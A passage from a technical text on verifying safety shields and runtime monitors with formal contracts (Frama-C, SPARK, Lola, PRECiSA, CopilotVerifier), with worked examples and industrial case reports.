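C allows two pointers to refer to the same memory. Suppose `cmd` points to `gap[3]`, every gap is 100 m, the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the learned controller's command is 0. The shield passes this command on, which overwrites `gap[3]` with 0. `brake` refers to the distances after the call, and one of them is now 0. It therefore requires a command of −5000, but the command is 0.

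The `\separated` clause excludes this case. Without it, `brake` fails verification even though the code looks correct, and the result contains no reference to overlapping memory. Frade gives students the same problem with a function that writes 10 through one pointer and 20 through another.

The developer could also write `\old(gap[j])`, the distance before the call, in the postconditions. The proof would then succeed without `\separated`, but the shield could still overwrite a distance with a command, and any later code that read the array would use that command as a distance. For this shield, `\separated` is the better choice.

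Not every function with two pointers needs the clause. Baudin and colleagues prove a function that swaps two values through pointers without it, because swapping a value with itself is harmless. *Secure Your Things* (Blanchard, Kosmatov and Loulergue, 2018) includes the clause in the contract for the same function, so every caller has to prove a condition the function doesn't need.

### Frame clauses

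The frame clause `assigns *cmd` lets the shield change only the output command and its own local variables. If a developer adds a line such as `last_gap = d;` to log the distance in a global variable, the clause fails verification until the developer adds `last_gap` to it.

Removing `assigns *cmd` causes failures in the functions that call `shield`, as in the earlier example with the global variable x, but not in `shield` itself. The missing clause therefore goes unnoticed unless someone verifies the callers.

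The frame clause also prevents the shield from meeting its contract by overwriting the distances. *Secure Your Things* gives a contract for a function that returns the larger of two values in memory. A function that sets both values to 0 and returns 0 meets that contract. Similarly, if the shield's contract made the array writable and had no frame clause, the shield could write 1,000,000 into every entry and pass any command, and both postconditions would hold for the new distances.

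Removing `assigns \nothing` from `min_gap` has a more confusing effect, because the errors appear in `shield`, which is correct, and not in `min_gap`, which needs the repair. All the remaining obligations of `min_gap` still hold, but two obligations fail in `shield`. Its frame clause fails because the call to `min_gap` might now write anywhere, and the check that `10000*d` doesn't overflow fails because the distances might no longer lie between 0 and 200,000.

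### The loop

Each time the program checks the loop condition, it has read entries 0 to i − 1. The invariant `lowest_so_far` states that m is no larger than any of these entries, and `entry_so_far` states that m equals one of them. After the last pass, i equals n, so the two invariants become the postconditions `lowest` and `entry`.

If the developer removes `lowest_so_far`, the proof of the postcondition `lowest` fails. Removing `entry_so_far` makes the proof of `entry` fail. In both cases the code and the contract are correct, but the user sees a postcondition marked "Unknown".

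Without `index`, WP can still prove that i is at least n when the loop ends, but it can no longer rule out that i is larger than n. The postcondition `lowest` still holds, because m is no larger than any entry before i. But `entry` fails, because the entry that equals m might lie beyond the end of the array.

A common mistake is to copy the loop condition and write the invariant as `1 <= i < n`. After the last pass, `i` equals `n`, so WP would fail to prove that the loop preserves this invariant.

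The line `loop assigns i, m` is the loop's frame clause. If the developer lists only `i`, the obligation for the assignment to `m` fails. If the developer adds `gap[0 .. n-1]` as a precaution, the loop's clause holds but the function's `assigns \nothing` fails. If the developer omits the loop's clause, the result depends on the verifier's default. Frade describes a default in which the loop inherits the function's frame clause. A verifier that assumed the loop could write anywhere would fail to prove `assigns \nothing`.

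The loop variant n − i shows that the loop ends. Without it, WP checks whether the program can reach the loop, and the termination goal fails because it can. *No Smoke without Fire* (Blanchard, Correnson and colleagues, 2024) explains that Frama-C has required termination by default only since version 29. With this requirement switched off, WP fully verifies an example that loops forever whenever its input is positive, even though its contract requires it to return 0 and the line after the loop returns 42. A shield stuck in such a loop would never send a command.

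A developer who makes several of these mistakes can't easily tell them apart. In *Your Proof Fails?*, Petiot, Kosmatov and colleagues (2015) take a fully proved program and consider four separate mistakes: a forgotten precondition, an increment of 2 instead of 1, a loop frame clause that is too wide, and a missing lemma. Each mistake causes a proof failure at the precondition of one call, at a nearby assertion, or at both. In the first two cases the code and the specification disagree, in the third a contract is too weak, and in the fourth the prover can't finish.

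Petiot and colleagues knew of no technique that could distinguish these causes automatically, so they built a tool, StaDy, to do it. It generates test inputs and looks for one that makes the running program violate an annotation. If it finds none, it looks for a contract that is too weak. In their initial experiments, StaDy diagnosed most proof failures.

A failed proof of `min_gap` doesn't change the results for `shield`, because WP uses the contract of `min_gap` in the shield's proof whether or not it has proved that contract. Mentré therefore advises proving everything before calling the program correct.

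### Squaring a speed

A signed 32-bit integer holds values up to 2,147,483,647. The smallest whole number whose square exceeds this limit is 46,341 (its square is 2,147,488,281). A speed of 46,341 mm/s is about 167 km/h, which many cars can reach.

The C standard leaves the result of a signed overflow undefined, but on many machines the number wraps around and becomes negative. At 50,000 mm/s (180 km/h), the rule requires a gap of 257 m. With wraparound, v² becomes −1,794,967,296 and the left-hand side becomes −1,724,827,296. This is less than 10,000d for any gap, including zero, so the shield passes every command.

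Two other parts of the inequality overflow even earlier. The sum on the left overflows at speeds above 45,644 mm/s, and the product `10000*d` overflows for gaps above 214,748 mm. The preconditions prevent both overflows by limiting the speed to 45,000 mm/s and the gap to 200,000 mm.

If the developer removes `0 <= v <= 45000`, WP can't prove the overflow check for `v*v`. In Frade's absolute-value example, the goal for such a check is called `typed_abs_assert_rte_signed_overflow` and its result is "Unknown". The name includes the function and the kind of error but not the speed at which it occurs. Baudin and colleagues describe an option, `-wp-counter-examples`, that makes some solvers search for values that might make the goal false, but they warn that these values may not be enough to make it false in practice.

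Without `-wp-rte`, the developer would see no failure. By default, WP treats `int` values as unbounded integers, so `brake` and `pass` hold at every speed. The only sign that the real program might behave differently is the warning about missing guards.

Changing the speed to an unsigned integer doesn't solve the problem. C defines unsigned arithmetic to wrap round, so by default there is no overflow check to fail. WP models the wraparound, and the postcondition `brake` fails instead. At 65,536 mm/s the square is 2³², which wraps round to 0.

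The range preconditions make the proof succeed, but they are a poor solution for a shield, because the proof then doesn't cover a car rolling downhill at 46 m/s. It is better to calculate in 64 bits:

```c
  long long need = (long long)v*v + 1400LL*v + 140000;
  if (need <= 10000LL*d)
```

No 32-bit speed or distance can make these expressions overflow, so the developer can delete both range preconditions and every obligation still holds.

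But deleting them introduces a new danger. The derivation of the rule assumes that the car doesn't reverse. For speeds between −1,291 and −109 mm/s, the left-hand side of the inequality is negative, so `clear` holds even for a gap of zero. If a faulty sensor reported −500 mm/s while the car stood right at an obstacle, the shield would pass a command to accelerate. The proof still succeeds because the code and the contract contain the same formula. The developer can fix this by adding `0 <= v &&` to the predicate and to the condition in the code, so that the shield brakes whenever the speed reading is negative.

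### Products of variables

SMT solvers have reliable methods for linear arithmetic, in which a formula may add variables and multiply them by constants. The term `10000*d` is linear, but `v*v` is not because it multiplies a variable by itself. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Solvers therefore handle products of variables with methods that work on many formulas but sometimes give up or run out of time. WP's default limit is two seconds per goal.

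The postconditions of the shield avoid most of this difficulty. The code and the predicate both contain `v*v`, so a solver can replace it with a single unknown q and compare q + 1400v + 140,000 with 10,000d, which is linear. The overflow check is harder, because the solver has to derive a limit on `v*v` from the limit on v. A developer can help by adding an intermediate step before the `if`:

```c
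  //@ assert v*v <= 45000*v;
```

This follows from multiplying both sides of v ≤ 45,000 by v, which is not negative. The remaining step, 45,000v ≤ 45,000², is linear. Both Frade and *Secure Your Things* recommend adding assertions of this kind when a proof fails.

Writing the code in the same form as the contract makes the proof easier, but it also makes it easier to copy a mistake from one to the other. If the code used (v + 200)² and the predicate used the expanded form, the solver would have to show that the two agree, so the proof would also catch an algebra mistake.

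Arithmetic in a loop can also overflow. *Secure Your Things* verifies a function that finds the integer square root of N by trying larger and larger values of R until (R + 1)² exceeds N. The precondition limits N to 1,000,000,000. If N could be any positive `int`, the loop could calculate 46,341² and overflow.

### Contracts that verify and still mislead

Suppose the developer writes only the postcondition `brake`, because it contains the safety requirement. The following shield then meets the contract:

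```c
void shield(const int *gap, int n, int v, int want, int *cmd) {
  *cmd = -5000;
}
```

This program keeps the car safe but never lets it move, and the postcondition `pass` excludes it. However, `pass` can't exclude unnecessary braking that the preconditions cause. At speeds above 44,025 mm/s, the rule requires a distance of more than 200 m, but the original preconditions allow at most 200 m. The shield therefore always brakes at these speeds, even on an empty road with a sensor that has a much longer range.

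The contract for `min_gap` could have a similar weakness. Without the postcondition `entry`, the function could always return the smallest possible `int`, much like the earlier maximum function that always returns `INT_MAX`. But this mistake would show up when verifying `shield`, which relies on `entry` to prove `pass` and to show that `10000*d` doesn't overflow.

A contract can also have a precondition that nothing satisfies. Suppose the sensor can't measure distances below 300 mm or above 200 m, and the developer mixes up the units:

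```c
    requires \forall integer j; 0 <= j < n ==> 300 <= gap[j];
    requires \forall integer j; 0 <= j < n ==> gap[j] <= 200;
```

Since n is at least 1, some gap would have to be both at least 300 and at most 200, so no input satisfies the precondition. Every statement about all allowed inputs is then true, and WP can prove the contract even for a shield that always accelerates. *No Smoke without Fire* gives a smaller example with the preconditions x < 0 and x > 0. WP proves all three goals for it, including that a function returning x returns 42.

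Any verified caller would expose the contradiction, because WP couldn't prove the precondition at the call. But a shield may have only one caller, perhaps a scheduler that nobody has verified. *No Smoke without Fire* describes another safeguard, the smoke test. With the option `-wp-smoke-tests`, WP tries to prove "false" from the preconditions and at selected points in the program. WP prints a warning if it succeeds, because either the assumptions contradict each other or the program can never reach that point.

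Smoke tests can miss contradictions, because the prover may fail to find one within its time limit. The company Thales used them while verifying a JavaCard virtual machine, which runs programs on smart cards. Of 2,350 smoke tests, 37 failed, all at points in the code that the project's assumptions deliberately excluded. With a time limit of one second instead of two, the prover missed five of the 37 failures. Checking the whole specification this way added only about 20 minutes to a proof that took more than four hours.

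The third misleading contract allows an empty list. Obstacle detectors often report nothing, so a developer may want the shield to accept `n = 0`. The developer changes the precondition to `0 <= n` and adds a branch that passes the command when the list is empty. Both postconditions still hold. An empty list has no entry that is too small, so `brake` requires nothing. Every entry is vacuously large enough, so `pass` requires the shield to pass the command, which the new branch does.

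The behaviour the contract requires for an empty list is correct if the road is clear. But the list is also empty if the camera has failed or the detector has missed a pedestrian, and the contract requires the same behaviour in those cases. Smoke tests don't catch this problem, because they look for contradictions and the contract has none. Keeping the precondition `1 <= n` only moves the decision to the caller, which may satisfy the precondition by inserting a made-up distance of 200,000.

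A better interface would give the shield the distance the sensor could see in the current period. The caller could add this distance to the list as if an obstacle stood there. The shield would then pass the command at 20 m/s with 200 m of clear view, and it would brake if the camera were blocked. The contract would cover a sensor that reports its own failure. It still wouldn't cover a detector that misses an obstacle in plain view, and how often this happens has to be measured.

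### Counting the lines

The original program has 13 lines of code and 23 lines of annotations, not counting blank lines. Mentré's example, a function that searches an array for a value, has a lower ratio of annotations to code, with 10 lines of annotations for 8 lines of code. The JavaCard project needed more than 30,000 lines of annotations for a program of over 7,000 lines, though it proved security properties of the whole system as well as contracts for single functions.

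To write 15 of the shield's 23 lines, a programmer needs to know C and the tool but not that the numbers are distances. These lines are the contract of `min_gap`, the five loop annotations, and the shield's clauses about array length, valid memory, separation and the frame. The loop annotations are the hardest to write because the programmer has to work out what is true partway through the calculation.

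Writing the other eight lines requires knowledge of the vehicle and its sensors. They are the two lines of the predicate, the two range preconditions and the four lines of `brake` and `pass`. The clause `1 <= n` arguably belongs with them, because somebody has to decide what an empty list means.

If one of the 15 tool-related lines is missing, an obligation usually fails, though the message may be unhelpful. Mistakes in the vehicle-related lines are more likely to go unnoticed. The proof still completes if a developer deletes `pass` or uses the wrong braking rate in both the predicate and the code.

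## Case reports: conventional monitors verified with contracts

Researchers have tried contracts on safety code from cars, trucks, drones and aircraft. None of these programs supervises a neural network, but several perform the same function as a shield's monitor or switching logic. In the two automotive projects, people wrote the contracts by hand. In the aviation projects, compilers generated most of the contracts, or researchers used a different kind of proof instead.

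### A lane-change manager at Zenuity

Zenuity, a developer of self-driving software in Gothenburg, had a module that tracked the stages of a lane change. It took requests from a planner to change left, change right or make no change, and sent commands to a path planner. In *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2019) checked one requirement on this module, that a car changing lane must move to the side it has indicated. Earlier work had already found that in some circumstances the car indicated right, checked the traffic on the right and then moved left. The study therefore shows how well different tools expose a known fault.

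The module was an object-oriented MATLAB program, so the team had to translate it by hand for each of three tools. The first was Supremica, which analyses finite-state models. The model of the module and the requirement together had about 1.5 million reachable states. Supremica found a violation in less than a second and printed the sequence of 43 events that led to it. The second tool was the model checker for TLA+, a language for describing how a system may move from one state to the next. The TLA+ version was 250 lines long, and the model checker found a violation with a trace of five steps.

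For the third tool, the team rewrote the module in SPARK. They began with a single contract for the whole program, found it insufficient, and added contracts to individual subprograms. They wrote the requirement that the indicated side must equal the side of the lane change as a postcondition of the subprogram that runs when the change is complete. SPARK proved most of the contracts automatically but reported that a few postconditions, including this one, might fail.

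Assuming the rewritten program kept the fault, the report was correct, and no further annotation could have produced a proof. But the team couldn't tell this from the output, because a missing intermediate assertion would have caused the same message. They would have had to review the failing paths by hand. Selvaraj and colleagues say counterexamples give easily the highest return on investment in an industrial setting, but SPARK's were not good enough here to distinguish a fault from a missing assertion.

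They attribute part of the trouble to writing the code first and then adding contracts until the requirement might follow. They recommend breaking the requirement down into contracts for the subprograms first, then writing code to satisfy them. They also say SPARK has an advantage over the other two tools because it works on source code and finds errors such as overflow and division by zero. Including such errors in the Supremica or TLA+ models would have made the models much more complex. The advantage was smaller than usual at Zenuity because the SPARK program was a translation of the MATLAB original.

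The paper concludes that the difficulty with all three tools lies in choosing the right level of abstraction and stating the properties, "not in learning them". This is weak evidence about ordinary developers, because the three researchers would be expected to find the tools easy to learn. They worked at Zenuity and Chalmers University of Technology, and one of them, Wolfgang Ahrendt, had co-edited a book on deductive verification.

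### Thirty-two requirements for a truck's steering

In a larger study, *Post-Hoc Formal Verification of Automotive Software with Informal Requirements*, Ung, Lidström and colleagues worked on a module from the truck manufacturer Scania that controls a backup power-steering unit, which takes over if the main unit fails. The module has about 1,400 lines of C in ten functions, and a scheduler calls its main function every 10 milliseconds. It contains no loops, so the verification needed no loop invariants. The study started from a Scania document with 32 safety requirements in plain English and pseudo-code.

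Eighteen of the requirements describe a single call of the main function. One of them requires the electric motor to be on if the backup circuit is handling the steering and the parking brake is off. Requirements like this translate fairly directly into postconditions. Three more describe sequences of calls, and six involve durations in seconds. The other five concern configuration and error handling, which Scania had implemented entirely in other modules, so the team could not verify them on the steering module.

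Requirements about sequences of calls need an extra step. One of them covers a failure of the speed signal. If the vehicle was standing still when the signal failed, the module must continue to treat it as standing still. The team first wrote such requirements in linear temporal logic, or LTL, which has operators for "always", "until" and "previously". In LTL, the requirement states that the variable for "moving" stays false until the signal recovers. A contract has no "until", so the team replaced it with a rule about a single call, which in simplified form looks like this:

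```c
ensures \old(speed_failed && !moving) ==> !moving;
```

If the signal had failed and the vehicle counted as stationary before the call, it must still count as stationary afterwards. Because this rule applies at every call, `moving` stays false for as long as the fault lasts. A shielded system stays inside its recoverable set by the same induction.

To derive the original requirement from the contract, the team had to assume that the scheduler keeps calling the module, that no other module changes `moving` between calls, and that the inputs don't change during a call. Frama-C checked none of these assumptions, and the team proved on paper that the contract implies the LTL formula. Because `moving` was a local variable, which a contract can't mention, the team added a ghost variable to mirror it.

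The team expressed durations in a logic with real-time intervals and then wrote contracts about timer variables, which increase by 10 at each call. One requirement is that the module must mark a flow sensor as faulty if the sensor keeps reporting flow for 1 second after the motor has been off for 5 seconds. The English text does not make clear whether the 1 second comes after the 5 seconds or may be the last part of them. The team chose the first reading and noted that the second was also reasonable.

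Frama-C proved all 21 contracts about single calls and sequences of calls, but timed out on all six that involved durations. Since a timeout doesn't show whether code is wrong, the team read the code and concluded that it did not meet the six requirements. They confirmed this by rewriting parts of it, after which the proofs succeeded. But discussions with Scania's engineers and the results of testing suggested that the original code did what the engineers wanted and that the requirements were wrong. The engineers had used the same requirements to write test cases, yet the team found no reports of failed tests, so the test cases must have followed the code rather than the requirements document.

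The 21 successful proofs are less independent of the code than they seem. Where the English requirements were ambiguous, the team studied the source code and assumed that it was right, so their interpretation is likely to agree with the program. The proofs also rely on contracts for library functions that nobody verified. Ung and colleagues say they cannot conclude that the module was correctly implemented, although they found no evidence that it was incorrect.

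The proofs took 475 seconds of computing time, but the human effort was far greater. Formalising the requirements took about 40 hours of meetings, each with two to five engineers, doctoral students and faculty members. The team then had to write contracts for the helper and library functions and add the ghost code. They estimate the effort at several hundred person-hours by research engineers and doctoral students. The annotations came to about 1,500 lines, slightly more than the module's own code.

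Verification took a lot of work even for these specialists, who knew the tool. The figures don't show how long a developer at Scania would need. Part of the work was finding out what the requirements meant, which no tool could have done. Much of the rest was bookkeeping, such as stating what each helper function reads, writes and returns. A compiler that generates the program already has this information and can write the annotations itself.

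### A compiler that writes contracts and invariants

Lola is a language for describing monitors. A Lola specification defines output streams, which are sequences of values, in terms of input streams such as sensor readings. A simplified monitor for a drone's altitude could contain this line:

```
output low: Bool := alt[-1,0] < 200 & alt < 200 & alt[1,0] < 200
```

The expression `alt[-1,0]` stands for the previous reading, or 0 if there is none, and `alt[1,0]` stands for the next reading. The monitor raises an alarm if three readings in a row are below 200, so it waits one step for the third reading. The user doesn't specify how the monitor stores the readings or in what order it calculates the outputs.

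*Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications*, by Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues, presents a compiler that translates Lola specifications into Rust programs with function contracts, loop invariants and assertions. The Viper toolset, through its Rust front end Prusti, then tries to prove that the program never crashes and always calculates the right outputs.

Lola defines outputs in terms of whole streams, which can grow forever, but the program keeps only the values it still needs, and the proof has to account for this difference. The altitude monitor needs three readings. Once the program has discarded a reading, its memory no longer contains enough to show that an earlier output was correct.

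The compiler therefore adds a ghost memory that keeps every value the monitor has ever received or calculated. Its central loop invariant states that the working memory agrees with the ghost memory. If the program keeps k values of a stream, and index 0 is the newest, then

working[i] = ghost[i] for every i from 0 to k − 1.

Suppose the readings so far are 250, 190, 180 and 170. The ghost memory holds all four, and the working memory holds 170, 180 and 190. If the next reading is 160, the program puts it into both memories and drops 190 from the working memory. The newest values agree because they are the same reading, and the other two agree because they agreed before and have moved back by one place. So the invariant still holds, and any output the program calculates from its three stored readings is the one Lola defines on the complete history. Ghost memory would eventually fill any computer,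 but the user needs it only for the proof and removes it from the program afterwards.

Before the main loop starts, there are too few readings for the invariant to make sense, so the compiler handles these steps with separate code that uses the default values. It adds assertions to show that the invariant holds when the loop begins. Because k is known for every stream, the compiler can also write out the invariant for each stored value instead of giving the solver a statement about all i. Rust's type system makes much of a frame clause unnecessary, because a function that receives the memory as a read-only reference can't change it.

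The user writes none of these annotations, but still has to wait for the solver. Finkbeiner and colleagues tried three monitors on a laptop-class machine with a dual-core processor:

| Monitor | Runs | Result | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone altitude | 20 | All verified | Median 225 s, never above 600 s |
| Network traffic | 20 | All verified | Median about 15 min, longest nearly 90 min |
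| Flight phases, after removal of divisions | 10 | 4 verified | 6 to 16 min for the successful runs |

The most informative case was the flight-phase monitor, whose original version failed verification because its specification divided by a value that could be zero. For example, the specification calculates how often data arrives by dividing 1 by the time since the last reading, which is zero if two readings have the same timestamp. Whoever wrote it presumably assumed this never happens. If the monitor crashed on such an input, the drone would be left unprotected.

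The researchers then rewrote the specification without division. Of ten runs on the new version, four succeeded, two had not finished after three hours, and four crashed or reported that some assertions might not hold. Only the solver's search differed between runs. One successful run is a valid proof, so a user can retry until a run succeeds. But a user who sees a failure can't tell whether to restart the solver or look for a mistake. Generated annotations can make this harder, because the user has to interpret a failed assertion they didn't write.

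Generating the code and the annotations with the same compiler could also hide errors. If the compiler mistranslates an operator in the specification, it could make the same mistake in both. The proof would then succeed despite the error, as it would if a developer copied a faulty braking rule into both a program and its contract.

### Rounding errors and unstable tests

Monitors often calculate with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. The rounding error is usually small, but it can send a program down the wrong branch when the program compares the result with a limit. Such a comparison, or test, is unstable if floating-point arithmetic gives a different answer than exact arithmetic would.

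*Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm* (Moscato, Titolo and colleagues) studies this problem in geofencing, where a program has to determine whether a drone is inside a permitted area. NASA's PolyCARP library represents the area as a polygon. One of its algorithms places the origin at the drone. For each edge of the polygon, it finds the quadrants of the two endpoints and counts how many axes the edge crosses, with a plus or minus sign for the direction. If the total over all edges is zero, the drone is outside.

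Suppose an edge runs from (1, 1) to (3, 2) and a drone is at (4, 1.0000000000000001). The first end of the edge is 10⁻¹⁶ below the drone. A 64-bit floating-point number rounds the drone's vertical coordinate to 1, so the computed difference is 0 and the program places this end of the edge in the quadrant above. With exact numbers the edge contributes −1 to the total, but the program counts 0.

An error in one edge's count does not always change the final answer. It does for a drone at about (2.0000000000000002, 1.5), just beside the same edge, where the exact algorithm returns 0 (outside) and the floating-point version returns 4 (inside). PolyCARP had dealt with such cases by adding a buffer zone around the polygon. But the first example shows that an edge can receive the wrong count even when the drone is well away from it. The researchers conjectured that errors in different edges then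 cancel out, but they knew of no proof.

Their tool, PRECiSA, starts from a version of the algorithm that uses exact real numbers. It calculates an upper limit e on the rounding error of each tested expression and replaces the test with two stricter ones. For a test of whether a number is at least zero, the result is roughly as follows, where `exact_x` stands for the real number that `x` approximates:

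```c
/*@ requires \abs(x - exact_x) <= e;
    ensures  \result != WARNING ==>
               (\result == 1 <==> exact_x >= 0); */
int not_negative(double x, double e) {
  if (x >= e) return 1;
  if (x < -e) return 0;
  return WARNING;
}
```

If the calculated value `x` is within e of the exact value, the exact value can't be negative when `x` is at least e, and must be negative when `x` is below −e. Between those limits the sign is uncertain, so the program returns a warning. This happens for the drone at (4, 1.0000000000000001), where the calculated difference is 0. With coordinates from −1,000 to 1,000, e is about 3.6 × 10⁻¹² for such a difference, so the range that produces a warning is very narrow.

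PRECiSA generates contracts of this form for the whole algorithm. The preconditions limit the rounding errors, and the postcondition is that any result other than a warning equals the result of the exact algorithm. A shield could use such a function safely by braking or turning back after a warning. But the contract doesn't limit how often warnings occur, so a function that always returned a warning would satisfy it, just as a shield that always brakes satisfies a contract with only the safety requirement. Some warnings will also be unnecessary, because PRECiSA's error limits are overestimates.

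In this first version, the user still had difficult work to do. The user had to supply PRECiSA with the loop invariant for the sum over the edges. Frama-C's proof obligations then had to be proved in PVS, an interactive theorem prover, which required expertise.

Applying the method to a larger program took more manual work. DAIDALUS is a NASA library that helps uncrewed aircraft detect and avoid other traffic. Its central concept is being "well clear", or far enough from another aircraft in distance and time that no collision is expected. In *A provably correct floating-point implementation of Well Clear Avionics Concepts*, Bernardes Ferreira, Moscato and colleagues found that PRECiSA could not process the library's PVS definitions because they used features such as functions that take other functions as arguments. The team rewrote the definitions by hand and proved in PVS that the new version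 was equivalent.

The definitions were also too complex for PRECiSA to analyse in one piece, so the team divided them into six cases, by whether the relative vertical velocity is upward, downward or zero and whether there is horizontal movement. PRECiSA generated C code and contracts for each case. The team then wrote a top-level C function that selects the right case, wrote its contract by hand, and interactively proved the proof obligations Frama-C generated.

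*Taming Floating-Point Rounding Errors with Proofs*, a later account by Titolo, describes a much easier process. A tool called ReFlow generates the C code and the contracts, and ready-made proof strategies in PVS prove the obligations automatically. Titolo writes that users therefore need no expertise in theorem proving or floating-point arithmetic to verify the generated program. But they still need a specification in PVS's own language, which few embedded-software developers know. The claim also comes from one of the tool's creators, not from a trial with new users.

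### Proving compiled monitors without contracts

NASA also uses a monitoring language called Copilot, which resembles Lola and compiles to C. Goodloe's *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* describes an earlier version of the Copilot toolchain that generated ACSL annotations for Frama-C to check. A newer tool, CopilotVerifier, does not use contracts. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* that it proves, for each compiled monitor, that the C program behaves exactly as the Copilot specification prescribes.

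CopilotVerifier proves three things with an SMT solver. First, the values in the program's memory initially equal the first values of the corresponding streams. Second, if memory and streams agree before a step, they also agree after it. Third, in each step, the program calls the same alarm functions as the specification, with the same arguments. By induction, the program and the specification behave identically forever. The condition that memory and streams agree serves the same purpose as the invariant in the Lola compiler, but it is built into the tool rather than annotated in the program.

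CopilotVerifier needs no loop invariants because Copilot's C code has no loops. Each call performs one step and stores a fixed number of values, so the solver can check the whole step at once. For a thermostat that averages the last five temperature readings, CopilotVerifier proves 5 goals about the initial values and 44 about a step. Thirty of those 44 establish that the program stays within its array bounds.

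CopilotVerifier can find mistakes in the Copilot compiler because it has its own definition of what a Copilot specification means. Running it on Copilot's test suite exposed several, including unsafe memory accesses and a sign function that returned 1 for zero instead of the specified 0. A compiler that generated both code and contracts might have put the same error into both. CopilotVerifier's definition of the language could also contain errors, which its developers try to avoid through careful engineering and comparison with Copilot's interpreter.

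The team also verified a monitor that detects when two aircraft are no longer well clear. The one substantial proof goal took less than a second, while DAIDALUS required rewriting, case division and interactive proofs. But the DAIDALUS proof compares the program with exact mathematics, whereas CopilotVerifier by default treats floating-point operations as unknown functions and shows only that the program applies the same operations in the same order as the specification. Its proof therefore succeeds even if the program reproduces an unstable test from the specification.

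In another application, drones at NASA's Langley Research Center flew with Copilot monitors that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The safety evidence for these monitors combined CopilotVerifier's proof, randomised tests for crashes, and measurements of running time and memory use.

Most proofs in CopilotVerifier need no annotations from the user, but some do. If a monitor adds 1 to a 32-bit input, the sum overflows when the input is the largest possible number, so in strict mode the proof fails until the user declares that the input is always smaller. Another example uses a stream that alternates between 1 and 0 to select an entry in a list of two. The selection is always valid, but CopilotVerifier checks a step starting from arbitrary stored values and can't rule out an index such as 7, so the user has to declare that the index is always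 below 2.

In both examples, CopilotVerifier assumes the declared property without proving it. A loop invariant in Frama-C is safer because a wrong one makes the proof fail. A wrong declaration in Copilot could allow a proof to succeed for a program that fails in flight.

CopilotVerifier also assumes that the functions the user writes to respond to alarms never overwrite the monitor's memory. In ACSL, a frame clause would state this assumption, and Frama-C could check it. CopilotVerifier analyses the program compiled at the lowest optimisation setting. If the version on the aircraft is compiled with more optimisation, the user has to trust the C compiler to preserve the program's behaviour.

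Scott and colleagues report that they completed the project in just under a year, with 1,854 lines of code for the verifier and 871 more in an existing library. The work required specialists, but each new monitor can reuse it. At Scania, by contrast, the several hundred hours went into annotations for a single module.

### Errors in the specification itself

If a specification is wrong, even a verified compiler will produce a wrong monitor from it. *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees*, by Baumeister, Dauer and colleagues, therefore extends Lola so that engineers can check the specification before they compile it. An engineer adds assumptions about the inputs and assertions about the outputs, and an SMT solver looks for a sequence of inputs that satisfies the assumptions but violates an assertion. If it finds one, the engineer has a concrete example of what would go wrong.

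ASTM F3269-21, an industry standard for uncrewed aircraft, partly motivated the paper. The standard describes an arrangement similar to Simplex, in which the advanced controller could be a neural network. One of the paper's examples has three fallback manoeuvres, or recoveries: braking during take-off, deploying a parachute in flight and climbing again during a failed landing. Activating two of them together could be disastrous, so the specification includes an assertion that this never happens.

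The team applied the method to ten specifications they had written earlier, after interviews with engineers at the German Aerospace Center. They had tested these specifications with flight logs and simulations and believed they were correct. Four contained errors, including wrong default values, a possible division by zero, a missing condition and a missing absolute value. A fifth determines which of two sensors to trust, but both sensors could reach exactly 50% and count as trustworthy at the same time.

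One error affected the fuel warnings. The specification was supposed to calculate the remaining share of fuel, but it contained the formula

(start − fuel) / start,

which gives the share already used. With a full tank the result is 0, so the monitor would report that fuel had fallen below 10%. With only 5% left, the result is 0.95 and no warning threshold applies. The engineers had added the assertion that once the fuel is below a threshold, it stays below. The solver found a counterexample, because the wrong value rises during the flight.

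Another specification was meant to detect a frozen acceleration sensor by comparing the latest reading with earlier ones. At the start of a flight there are no earlier readings, so the monitor used 0 in their place. If the first reading was also 0, the monitor flagged the sensor as frozen. A simulation would reveal this only if its first reading were 0.

These results are some of the strongest evidence that specifications need checking separately from code. No contract derived from the faulty fuel formula could have revealed the mistake, because the program implemented the formula correctly. The assertion exposed the mistake because it drew on what the engineers knew about fuel independently of the formula. But somebody had to think of that assertion, and the tool would have accepted the specification without it.

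A proof can also depend on its assumptions more than it appears to. In the example with three recoveries, the parachute opens only if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, and the renewed climb happens only during a landing. The proof that the two never coincide relies on the specification's assumption that an aircraft never leaves its permitted area while landing, which a strong wind might make false. Baumeister and colleagues therefore generate extra streams that check the assumptions during the flight and switch on checks of the assertions when an assumption fails.

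Users may also have to think about invariants. The paper gives a small specification in which a value called `sum` is always 0, and asserts that it never exceeds 100. The solver rejects this assertion because it assumes only that the earlier value was at most 100. The specification adds up to 10 to any earlier value above 10, so an earlier value of 95 could rise above 100. The engineer could instead assert that `sum` never exceeds 10. This stronger assertion holds at every step, because the specification resets any earlier value of at most 10 to 0, and it implies the original one. Finding it takes the same kind of reasoning as finding a loop invariant.

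### What generation leaves to the user

For the braking shield in C, 15 of the 23 lines of annotations concerned memory, loops and frame conditions. Lola's compiler generates such annotations, and CopilotVerifier usually makes them unnecessary, so a developer who uses either tool can avoid most of what makes a contract language hard to learn. However, both tools require a restricted language in which every stream needs only a limited number of stored values. The developer would have to rewrite existing C code, such as Scania's, and learn to work with streams, defaults and offsets. Several of the mistakes in the German Aerospace Center's specifications involved these features.

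The other eight lines held the braking rule, the input ranges and the required response. A generator needs this information as input. It can't check whether 5 m/s² is a realistic braking rate, or whether a formula correctly expresses the informal goal. Goodloe gives the example of a self-driving car that must not hit a pedestrian. "Maintain five meters distance from any object in the vehicle path" is more precise, but it may not be what the expert wanted.

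Even an official specification can be inadequate. Titolo describes an algorithm that aircraft use to encode the positions they broadcast to one another. Pilots and manufacturers had reported wrong positions. A formal proof showed that the published requirements did not guarantee the intended precision, even with exact arithmetic, so flawless C code generated from them would not have solved the problem. The researchers had to tighten the requirements before they could prove the algorithm correct.

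Some simple checks can help users examine a formula they have written. One of Goodloe's examples is a rule that determines which manoeuvres keep two aircraft apart. The relative position and velocity have opposite signs when seen from the other aircraft, so the rule should give the same result when both signs change. Copilot's prover confirmed this automatically. Other properties of the rule involved continuous mathematics that the automatic tools couldn't handle, so researchers had to prove them in PVS.

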